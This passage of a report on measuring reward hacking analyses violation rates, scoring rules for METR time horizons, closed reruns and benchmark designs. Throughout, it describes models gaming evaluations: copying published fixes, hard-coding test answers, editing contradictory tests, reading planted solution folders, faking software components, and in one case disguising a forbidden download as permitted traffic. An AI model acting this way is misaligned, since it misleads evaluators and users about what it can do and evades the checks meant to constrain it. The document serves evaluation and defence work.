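Fable 5.1 failed 13 of the 49 tasks in the comparison, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. Luo and colleagues therefore recalculated Fable 5's rate on the 36 tasks that both models passed. Fable 5 committed violations on 24 of them (66.7%), compared with 11.1% for Fable 5.1. Task selection explains about 7 points of the original 62-point difference.

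| Denominator | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared tasks that each model passed | 36/49 = 73.5% | 4/36 = 11.1% |
| The 36 tasks that both passed | 24/36 = 66.7% | 4/36 = 11.1% |
| All 49 compared tasks | 36/49 = 73.5% | 4/49 = 8.2% |
| All 70 tasks attempted | 39/70 = 55.7% | 4/70 = 5.7% |

The correction makes the comparison fairer by holding the tasks constant, but it leaves out tasks that Fable 5.1 may have failed because it gave up an exploit. The last two rows are better for measuring how often each model passes by cheating, because they keep those failures in the denominator and count every failed task as free of violations.

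That could be too generous, because the judges never looked at failed runs, and Fable 5.1 may have tried and failed to cheat on some of the 13 tasks. Even if it tried on all of them, it would have exploited or tried to exploit 17 of the 49 tasks, or 35%, which is less than half of Fable 5's rate. So the rate did fall between the two models in these runs, whatever the cause.

Selection matters less for OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra passed eight fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on all eight, it would still have violations on at least 63 of the other 96 tasks (66%), while GPT-6 Astra had none. It is also odd that both older OpenAI models passed all 104 tasks. Tasks they would have failed may never have entered the sample, in which case "tasks attempted" means little more than "tasks passed" for those models.

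On Terminal-Bench, four of GPT-5.6 Sol's ten violations were on tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed. Restricting the comparison to the 68 tasks that both models passed lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.8% to 8.8%.

### Counting by run, by task or by verdict

Luo and colleagues count a task as a violation if any passing attempt at it was one. The more attempts a model makes, the more chances it has to be caught. If each attempt has a probability p of containing a violation, and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one in k attempts is

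1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 10%, one attempt gives a task-level rate of 10%, and three attempts give 27%.

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each SWE-bench Pro task, and Fable 5 had one. If all of Opus 4.7's attempts passed, its 12 tasks with violations could include 12 to 36 violating attempts out of 147, or 8% to 24%. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is therefore probably steeper than the rise in the published rates.

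On SWE Atlas, where agents write tests, the same problem exaggerates the drop in violation rate from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. Fable 5 had three attempts per task and a rate of 10%, while Fable 5.1 had one attempt and a rate of 2%. Counted by attempt, Fable 5's rate could be as low as 3.3%, which would shrink the difference from 8 percentage points to 1.3.

The formula can't reliably convert one kind of rate into the other, because attempts at the same task face the same weaknesses and so are rarely independent. The problem is worse when the agent remembers its earlier attempts, as in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where the main results count sequences of three games. A sequence counts as hacked whether the agent hacks one game or all three. In a longer experiment with a word-guessing game, models often played several games before they found the hidden solution file, then used it in almost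 every later game. Evaluators can avoid the problem by publishing the number of runs on each task and how many were hacked.

Some hack rates count judges' verdicts instead of runs. *BAITBENCH*, which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reports an overall rate of 57.1%, which is the share of individual verdicts that called a run a hack. If exactly two of three judges call each run a hack, the rate is 67% of verdicts but 100% of runs by majority vote. If only one of the three does, the rates are 33% and 0%.

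The mix of tasks matters at least as much. *BAITBENCH*'s judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of cases on a task whose shortcut involved overlapping entities in the data, but in only 16.3% on a classification task whose data contained no real pattern to learn. A benchmark with nine tasks of the first kind for every one of the second would have an average hack rate of about 76%, and the reverse mix would have one of about 23%, even if no model behaved differently on either task.

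### Partial credit

All of these rates assume that a run either passes or fails, but many tasks award points. Suppose a task scores a program on ten tests. An agent writes code that passes six honestly and adds stored answers for the other four. The agent needed the exploit to pass if the pass mark is eight, but not if it is five.

Users of GSO can adjust its pass mark. By default, a solution must achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speed-up, but the leaderboard can also show results for lower marks, down to requiring only that the code still work. Raising the mark reduces the share of attempts that are passing hacks, from 18% when only the correctness tests count to 1–5% at the default. When Shetty and Jain penalised even these few hacks, o3 dropped from second place on the leaderboard to sixth.

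Luo and colleagues avoid choosing a pass mark by examining only runs with full credit. The rule is clear, but it excludes near misses. In one task, an agent had to reconstruct a digital model of a robot arm. Its best attempt scored 0.968 out of 1 on the task's own measure but received no credit, so the judges never examined it. The judges would also miss an exploit that raised a score from 0.5 to 0.9.

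Where the points mean something, evaluators could measure the share of credit that is unearned:

(credit awarded − credit earned honestly) / credit awarded.

For the program with four stored answers, this is (10 − 6)/10, or 40%. Evaluators can calculate it if they can remove the stored answers and rerun the tests, but not if the agent copied a published solution.

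## Estimating what a model can do without the exploit

Evaluators who find exploits in a set of runs must choose how to score those runs before publishing a result. In a June 2026 case, the result depended almost entirely on that choice. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same harness. Some of the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. On another task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

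### One model, three time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it and timing them. It runs the model several times on every task, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

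METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the curve, which is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR normally scores a run as a failure if the model cheats. Under that rule, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

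Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

Expressing the horizons in hours makes the disagreement look larger than it is. If β is 0.6, roughly the value that METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, horizons of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours correspond to success rates of about 45%, 71% and 84% on a task that takes a person 16 hours. The longest horizon is 24 times the shortest, but the corresponding success rate is less than twice as high. Moderate differences in success on the longest tasks become enormous differences in hours because the curve has to extend far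 beyond the data. Even within the data, equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The suite also has few long tasks to fit the curve to. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged runs, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

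METR has since extended the suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results in November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates depend less on extrapolation, but evaluators still have to decide how to score runs in which the model cheated.

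### What each scoring rule assumes

The three rules treat clean runs identically and differ only in what they assume about the flagged ones. Let e be the share of runs with a flagged exploit, q the pass rate in all the other runs, and x the rate at which the flagged runs would have passed without the exploit. The honest pass rate is then

(1 − e)q + ex.

Evaluators can measure e and q, but not x, because it concerns runs that never happened. Scoring runs flagged as exploits as failures sets x to zero. Accepting the verifier's verdict on them sets x to the rate at which they passed. Discarding them sets x equal to q, which assumes the model would have done as well in those runs as in the rest.

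The invented model A used exploits in 35 of its 100 runs. It passed 30 of those runs and 45 of the other 65. Counting the 30 passes with exploits as failures gives a pass rate of 45%, counting them as successes gives 75%, and discarding all 35 runs with exploits gives 45/65, or 69.2%. A careful reader found correct work in 60 of the 100 runs, so all three estimates are wrong.

The most accurate rule depends on when a model cheats. The next table describes three invented models that could each pass 60% of their runs without cheating. Their exploits always work, and the evaluator catches every one.

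| When the model cheats | Exploits as failures | Exploits as successes | Exploits discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever it would otherwise fail | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| In half of its runs, chosen at random | 30% | 80% | 60% |
| In half of the runs it would have passed anyway | 30% | 60% | 43% |

Each rule is exactly right for one of these models and badly wrong for another. Gui observed that models usually start honestly and look for the answer once they stall, which is closest to the first row. If GPT-5.6 Sol behaved that way, METR's usual rule was sensible, and discarding the flagged runs would have left mainly the attempts that were going well.

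Discarding runs that contain exploits can even give a higher score than counting every run that passes the verifier, exploits included. This happens whenever exploit runs pass less often than clean runs. In *SWE-Marathon*, the benchmark's defences stopped every attempted bypass, so discarding those runs would remove only failures and raise the score above the verifier's.

Scoring exploits as failures gives a lower limit on the honest pass rate, and scoring them as successes gives an upper limit, but only if the evaluator caught every exploit that led to a pass and every clean pass is correct. Five of model A's clean passes were wrong, so its lower limit should be 40%. The upper limit may also be too low if the model tried an exploit and failed on tasks where honest work would have passed.

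These limits apply to pass rates but not always to time horizons. When METR changed its data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Scoring an exploit on a five-minute task as a failure could therefore raise a strong model's horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates moved in the expected direction, probably because so many of its exploits were on long tasks.

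### Running the tasks again with the route closed

A closed rerun measures how often the model passes when the exploit is blocked, so we no longer need to make an assumption about x.

After finding that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the published fix, Cursor reran the model in a closed environment. According to Jain, Cursor removed each project's stored history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and cut off the internet except for software package downloads from an approved list of sources. The model's score dropped from 87.1% to 73.0%.

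The benchmark has 731 tasks, so the first score is about 637 passes, of which about 401 used a retrieved fix. The second score is about 534 passes, a net loss of 103. If the block affected only the tasks where the model had retrieved the fix, and nothing else changed, then the model needed the fix for 103 of those 401 tasks, roughly a quarter, and could have solved the other 300 or so without it.

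These figures can also be used to compare the scoring rules. METR's usual rule would take away all 401 passes, leaving 236 and a score of 32%. Letting the verdicts stand gives 87%. Cursor's auditor found copying from the web in 57% of all runs, so discarding the flagged runs leaves at most 314 and gives a score of at least 75%. The model scored 73% in the closed rerun, about 40 points higher than under METR's rule. That rule suits a model that cheats when it is stuck, but it is a poor fit for this one, which routinely looks up the answer.

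*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI and Reflection AI, describes a repaired version of the same benchmark and reports a similar comparison. During the repairs, a frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114, so it needed the exploit on about a third of them. This comparison is more direct than Cursor's because it tracks the specific tasks on which the model copied, whereas Cursor's estimate infers them from two totals.

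Another 2026 repair of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, also compared results task by task. Dan and colleagues report that blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. That is a net loss of 171 tasks, or about 23 percentage points if the model attempted all 731.

How far a model's score drops when the exploit routes are closed varies widely. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's rerun, while Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. More than a quarter of Composer's passes depended on the open routes, and Jain no longer treats its ordinary score as reliable. But Jain gives no retrieval rate for Composer, so it is unclear how many of its exploits were on tasks it could have solved anyway.

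Closing the routes can also change which model looks better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering several programming languages, Cursor reports these scores:

| Model | Routes open | Routes closed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% |

The labels in brackets show each model's effort setting. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0 when the routes were closed, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two came from the open routes. Composer 2.5 was very slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 with the routes open, but more than three points behind with them closed.

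### Four types of task

If a model's result on each task were fixed, every task would be one of four types, depending on whether the model passes it with the route open and with it closed. The last column shows how many tasks of each type would fit Cursor's two scores for Opus 4.8 Max.

| Type of task | Route open | Route closed | Possible number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed either way | Pass | Pass | 440 to 534 |
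| Passed only with the exploit | Pass | Fail | 103 to 197 |
| Passed only without the exploit | Fail | Pass | 0 to 94 |
| Never passed | Fail | Fail | 0 to 94 |

The ranges are wide because two pass rates cannot separate the four types. Write b for the number of tasks that the model passes only with the exploit and c for the number it passes only without it. Moving from open to closed loses b passes and gains c, so the drop in the score reveals only

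b − c.

Cursor's difference of 103 could mean 103 losses and no gains, or 197 losses and 94 gains. If all the losses were on tasks where the model had retrieved the fix, it needed the exploit on between 26% and 49% of those tasks, so "roughly a quarter" is the low end of the range.

Cheating can make a model fail a task it would otherwise pass. Searching for a fix takes time that the agent could spend on the repair, and the agent may copy a fix badly or copy the wrong one. Opus 4.8 might have solved some of the tasks it failed after finding the fix if it had worked on them itself.

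Results for each task, like those from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, separate the 186 losses from the 15 gains, but they don't solve the problem because models are inconsistent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose a model never cheats and has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. An evaluator runs every task once with an exploit available and once with it blocked. On average, the model will pass 16 tasks in the first run and fail them in the second, and do the reverse on another 16. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model needed the exploit on the first 16.

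Losses and gains due to luck should roughly balance, so the difference between them is much more trustworthy than either number alone. Luck can't plausibly explain a split of 186 losses to 15 gains in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. But some of the 186 losses are probably bad luck, so not all of them show that the model needed the exploit.

By the same reasoning, if each of Cursor's scores comes from one run per task, random variation gives the net loss a standard error of at most 15 tasks. A 95% interval then runs from about 73 to 133 tasks, or 18% to 33% of the retrieved passes. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the true share could easily be a fifth or a third rather than the estimated quarter. The interval covers only random variation, not the uncertainty about offsetting gains.

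To classify a single task, an evaluator needs many runs of it. Instead of a type, each task then has two probabilities of success, one with the route open and one with it closed, and the exploit's contribution is the difference between them. With n runs under each condition and a chance of success near one half, the standard error of that difference is

√(1 / 2n).

METR normally runs each task six times. Six runs per condition give an error of 29 percentage points, and reducing that to 10 takes 50 runs per condition. Evaluators who want only the average across hundreds of tasks need far fewer runs of each task, because the errors on individual tasks largely cancel out.

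Rerunning only the flagged runs and keeping the clean ones costs less, but it inflates the estimate because the model gets a second chance at exactly the runs that were going badly. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task honestly and cheats whenever it gets stuck. Half of its runs are clean passes. The evaluator reruns the other half, and half of those now pass, so the combined score is 75% even though the model's honest rate is 50%. Rerunning every task, whether or not the first run contained an exploit, avoids this.

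### Lost tools, new exploits and other changes

Rerunning a task with the exploit blocked should remove only the exploit, but blocks are rarely that precise. They may also stop an agent from looking up documentation or downloading software packages, which programmers do for legitimate reasons. The agent may then fail tasks it could have solved honestly, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it had needed the exploit.

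Cursor reduced this risk by letting packages through. Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point under the block, so it can't have depended much on anything the block removed. But newer models may make more legitimate use of the web, so this result doesn't rule out the risk for Opus 4.8. A better check would be to rerun the tasks that Opus 4.8 solved without retrieving anything, both with and without the block. If it does worse with the block, the block itself is impairing legitimate work.

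Dan and colleagues used a stricter block that let the agent reach only the service running the model. Each of the 642 tasks in their final version was still solved by at least one of the systems they tested, and Anthropic's Opus 5 solved 99.4%. So the block made no task impossible, though a weaker model might have needed documentation that a stronger one did without. The team had also prepared the tasks, in a few cases by telling the agent that there was no network or which version of a package to expect.

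Closing one route may also push an agent towards another. When some agents in Dan and colleagues' tests could not download a software component, they made a fake version of it outside the files they were submitting. Google's Gemini did this on three tasks, and the models Opus 5 and Inkling also did it. These runs passed when tested on the agent's machine, but failed when the evaluators copied only the submitted changes to a clean machine and tested them there. In another run, Gemini disguised a forbidden download request as traffic to the permitted service, but the service refused it.

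If the agent finds a new exploit, its closed score is too high and the old exploit looks less necessary than it was. If the agent loses a useful tool, its closed score is too low and the exploit looks more necessary. These errors can cancel out and leave a plausible figure that is right only by accident. Evaluators therefore need to read the closed runs as carefully as the open ones. Testing on a clean machine helps, but it can't catch a fake component that the agent includes in its submission, so Dan and colleagues inspect submissions for those separately.

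Repairs to the verifier can also distort this estimate. In the older version of SWE-Bench Pro, 44 runs failed because the agents had edited files that the hidden tests also needed to change, which kept the verifier from installing its tests. The new version fixes this, so the difference between a model's old and new scores combines passes lost to the network block with passes gained from a fairer verifier. That difference therefore underestimates how much the exploits had raised the old score.

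The instructions have to stay the same too. Jain found that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. An evaluator who closes the routes to the exploit and also adds a stern warning won't know which change affected the score.

### Blocking a route and blocking the information

Evaluators usually test a repair by replaying the recorded exploit and checking that it no longer works. Luo and colleagues call this route closure and distinguish it from empirical channel closure, which requires that no fresh attempt by the agents reaches the protected information by any route. The second standard depends on which agents the evaluators tried and how many attempts they made, so it can't prove that the information is out of reach. Luo and colleagues followed three tasks through repair and reran them.

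In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent copied the published fix from the project's stored history. The task's settings also contained a reference to the fix, but the evaluation software never used that field, so deleting the reference would have looked like a repair without changing anything. Removing the history from the machine worked, whether a person or software made the repair. The replayed exploit then failed, and fresh runs solved the task legitimately.

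The robot-arm task from Agents' Last Exam needed a broader block. Three models had each found a published description of the robot at a different online source. Blocking those three addresses would have left any other copy available, so Luo and colleagues cut off all outside network access. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine passed, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 worked out the robot's joints from the geometry of the supplied parts.

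Retrieval made a far bigger difference for these models on this task than for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. But one model's three failures were all near misses, so a simple pass rate would understate its ability.

The third task shows why replaying an exploit is not enough to confirm a repair. An early repair removed the route through the project's history, and the recorded exploit failed, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine. In seven fresh attempts, one agent found it. Luo and colleagues removed the copy and tried again with two models. One attempt passed legitimately, and none accessed the hidden test.

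A few reruns can easily miss leaks like this. If an agent has a one-in-seven chance of finding the copy on each attempt, four attempts will all miss it 54% of the time, and seven will all miss it 34% of the time. After nine attempts without a leak, as on the robot-arm task, the chance per attempt could still be as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level. An evaluator estimating ability across hundreds of tasks can tolerate an occasional leak, but one who wants to reuse a single repaired task needs many more attempts.

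The fixes in SWE-Bench Pro were public before developers trained the models that Dan and colleagues tested, and the researchers acknowledge that their precautions do not prevent memorisation. Some of the 237 solutions that held up without GitHub may therefore have come from memory. A closed rerun estimates how often a model passes without the blocked exploit. For this reason among others, that rate may be higher than the rate at which the model could solve comparable new problems. Cursor prefers to build its own tests from code that was never public.

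## Test designs that make gaming visible

Most benchmarks record little more than whether a run passed, which is a weak basis for judging ability. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated tool called BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Evaluators can repair a benchmark after finding exploits, but they can also design one so that gaming shows up in the results.

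The designs below show more about whether the agent attempted an exploit and whether its work was correct, but each misses some cases.

### Held-out tests

The simplest design hides some of the tests from the model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the difference between results on the visible and held-out tests.

The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. It can run these tests as often as it likes while it works. The evaluators then run a second set that it has never seen, in which each test combines several features. For a database program, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test asks for all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes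 both sets. The measure is

Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

One of the 30 tasks is to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software directing the search chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

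Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs suggests that a positive Δ is not always a sign of gaming, although they call Δ the reward hacking gap and treat any positive value as such a sign. They found that deliberate exploits like the stored table were rare. Far more often, a program's features worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points, and Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate reward hacking. Even the genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points.

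Honest work should usually show some gap, because the held-out tests are harder. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time, and each visible test uses one feature while each held-out test uses four. If the errors are independent, the program passes 95% of the visible tests but only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the held-out ones, a gap of 14 points. At 90% per feature, the gap is 24 points. A less able agent can therefore have a larger gap without cheating more, which may partly explain why weaker models had larger gaps on SpecBench.

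Adding more tests to the visible set doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points. The database agent apparently lacked information about what to fix, while the compiler agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once.

Evaluators could compare an agent's gap with the gap for programs that reviewers have judged honest, just as Koretz and Béguin compared groups of schools to allow for harder audit items. On standard coding problems, *Countdown-Code* uses a judge model to separate programs that exploit the visible tests from programs that are merely wrong, rather than treating failure on hidden tests as proof of hacking.

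Held-out tests can't detect an exploit that comes with correct work. The leap-year run and a copied program that works would both have a gap of zero, just like an honest success.

### Impossible tasks

*ImpossibleBench*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), avoids confusing bugs with exploits by using tasks that an agent should not be able to pass honestly. The researchers have a language model alter the tests of an existing coding task so that they contradict the specification. The model either changes one expected answer or adds a test that requires a different answer for the same input. For tasks from SWE-bench, the researchers confirm that neither the original solution nor an unchanged program can pass. This check removed 8.8% of the alterations that changed an answer and 3.4% of those that added a test.

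The agent can read and edit the tests, but its instructions are to leave them alone, follow the specification, and stop and explain if the tests are wrong. It has up to ten attempts. The pass rate serves as the cheating rate, and the ideal score is zero.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed answer. Its pass rate on LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests was 92% under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible. An agent that special-cased a test under those instructions may have misjudged which demand mattered more to the user.

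This design detects only exploits that lead to a pass. An agent that tried to cheat and failed and one that reported the contradiction both fail the tests, so the design can't tell them apart. A pass also isn't quite conclusive evidence of gaming. When the researchers hid the tests, the pass rate dropped to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs written broadly enough to allow for unexpected tests.

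A correct solution fails the contradictory tests, so an agent can pass only with an exploit. This rules out the usual mixed run, in which a correct solution would have passed anyway. But a run may still contain correct work, since an agent can write what the specification asks for and then edit the test that contradicts it. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by modifying tests, so such runs could be common. *ImpossibleBench* counts them all as cheating. That is a fair judgement of the agents' conduct, because the instructions forbade editing the tests, but some of the programs may have been correct.

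The main limitation of the design is that it doesn't test what a model does when it could succeed honestly. A model that cheats only when it is stuck can get the same score as one that cheats at every opportunity.

### A known answer beside an open loophole

*Countdown-Code* uses tasks that a model can solve, and that are simple enough for software to verify exactly whether an answer is correct. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers, using each once, to reach the target. For example, given 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 23, it could answer 2 + 3 × 7.

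The problem and a blank for the answer are in one file, and the test is in another. The model can edit both. It can therefore solve the problem, change the target to something easier or make the test accept anything. The researchers calculate two rewards:

- The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes after the model's edits.
- The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem.

A run is a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. This measures the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, which Moya and colleagues showed cannot be determined from training logs alone.

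The researchers used the two rewards to study how hacking spreads from one model to another. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the remaining solutions were hacks. They trained smaller models on these examples, then used reinforcement learning with the proxy reward. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had not learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but it hacked up to 96% of the problems when it was trained on the examples first. When the researchers removed the hacks before training, its hack rate stayed near zero and its true reward reached about 0.78. With only the proxy reward, the hacking model would have looked successful.

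A run that finds the right answer and also disables the test has a true reward of 1, so it doesn't count as a hack. The researchers point out that comparing the files before and after a run would catch every hack, because a wrong answer can't pass unless the model edits the problem or the test. The comparison would also flag runs that altered the test but gave a correct answer. Evaluators who used both the true reward and the file comparison could therefore count the mixed runs, in which the model made improper edits but got the right answer.

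Few real tasks have answers this easy to check. When the researchers tested their models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, they had to rely on a judge model to identify hacks. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the hack rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 4% before the training to 41% after it. This suggests that the habit carried over to other tasks, but the measurement is less exact than in the arithmetic game.

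### Planted exploits with automatic detection

Evaluators can also plant an exploit and check whether the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* does this in 21 text games by giving the agent a simulated file system. In single-player games, the researchers hide a file containing the solution or introduce a bug into the rules. In two-player games, they leave files that reveal the opponent's instructions or let the agent alter what the opponent reads. Software records every use of these exploits, so nobody has to interpret the run to find them.

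On average, models opened the hidden solution in 12.7% of the three-game sequences where one was available and exploited the bug in 34.8%. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of sequences. An evaluator who had planted only solution files would have found no hacking by this model.

The benchmark measures ability by the win rate in games without a hack, which excludes the flagged runs. This can overstate ability because the remaining games are probably easier than average. In the researchers' experiments, models generally hacked more as the games got harder.

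*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 command-line tasks. The software puts each task's reference solution and tests in a folder the agent can reach, along with a note explaining what the files are for. File monitors record any access. The researchers ran five models on every task under several sets of instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

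| Model | No warning | General warning against exploits | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

A general warning roughly halved how often four of the models accessed the files, but Gemini accessed them more often with the warning than without it.

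Roth and colleagues call their detector "sound but not complete". Every flag corresponds to a real access to the folder, but the detector classifies an agent as honest if it exploits only other weaknesses in the task. They therefore describe their rates as lower bounds on reward hacking.

That description assumes every access is a hack, which is debatable. The note in the folder describes the files' purpose but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The monitors count that run the same as one where an agent quietly copies the solution. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* acknowledges that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. The rates from runs with an explicit prohibition are easier to interpret, because an agent that reads the folder is then clearly breaking a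 rule.

Gui found that models usually cheat once they stall, but here, among the runs with a general warning in which the model hacked, half had their first hack in the first quarter of the run. Models may cheat earlier when the answer is easier to find, and an agent that begins by listing the available files will find this folder at once.

Both benchmarks classify mixed runs by the agent's conduct, so an agent that opens the solution counts as hacking even if it then does all the work itself. In one run, Kimi K3 planned to use the reference program to check its understanding of the task. The monitors can't determine how much that helped.

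### Optional shortcuts in solvable tasks

*BAITBENCH* puts the shortcut in the data instead of in a stray file. In two of its three tasks, an agent writes a program that predicts a number for each row of a table. The agent sees the program's score on a public test set, and the evaluators later run the program on held-out data.

In one of these tasks, many rows come from the same source, such as a single user. The number to predict is

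y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise.

Here x contains the row's 50 features and β the weights that apply to every row, so βᵀx is the part the agent can learn honestly. The offset bₑ depends only on the source e. The same sources appear in the training data and the public test, so the agent can estimate an offset by averaging the known values for that source. The held-out data contains only new sources, so this shortcut doesn't work there.

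In the second task, the training data contains hidden near-copies of the public test rows. In the third, the agent has to predict labels that are coin flips, so no honest method can be expected to beat 50%. If the agent scores well above that on the public test, it must have fitted its program to that test's labels.

On the two number-prediction tasks, the error was typically about 1.0 higher on the held-out data than on the public test when judges labelled the run a hack, and only 0.012 higher when they did not. The judges saw the held-out scores before deciding, so this difference doesn't independently confirm their labels. Most runs they cleared also did slightly worse on the held-out data, so a small gap is again normal for honest work.

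The judges count an exploit only if it affects the submitted program. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the public test labels and used them to choose between candidate programs, which was against the rules. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the submitted program contained no trace of the labels and did no better than chance on the held-out data. This helps explain why the hack rate was much lower on that task than on the one with shared sources. If a program combines honest prediction with the shortcut, its held-out score should still reflect the honest part, because the general pattern also applies to new sources.

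*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) records how the agent behaved separately from whether its answer was correct. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as cleaning data or searching logs, and the shortcuts resemble weaknesses in existing evaluations. A grader that the agent can't reach recomputes the correct answer. Separate software uses fixed rules to check the record of the run for exploits.

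In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. An honest solution takes about eight steps, but o3 found a leftover index and copied the answers from it in two steps. The benchmark recorded the run as both a success and an exploit. No other design here handles a mixed result as clearly, but this doesn't show whether o3 could have found the identifiers without the index.

Across 13 models, exploit rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Overall, o3 succeeded in 87.9% of its runs and used exploits in 11.8%. These totals don't show how often it did both, which could be anywhere from zero to 11.8% of runs. A table that counts runs by both success and exploit use would be more useful than two separate rates.

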